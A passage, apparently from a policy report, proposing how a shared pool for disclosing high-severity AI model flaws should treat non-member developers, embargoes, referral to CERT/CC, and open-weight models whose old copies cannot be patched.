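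A pool should warn any developer, member or not, whose model has a flaw graded high or critical. If the developer accepts the embargo, the pool should also give it enough detail to repair the flaw. Members would also get other benefits, including help with repairs, retests, reports of lesser flaws and shared test data. A non-member that wants an evaluator for two weeks, as D had, would have to join or pay the full cost. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

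If a non-member refuses the embargo or doesn't answer, the administrator can pass the report to CERT/CC, which has experience with uncooperative companies. Models that anyone can download are harder to handle because the developer can't repair copies people already have. The pool should warn the websites that host such a model and the larger companies known to use it. It should also keep the details of the attack secret after the developer releases a repaired version, since the old copies will still have the flaw.
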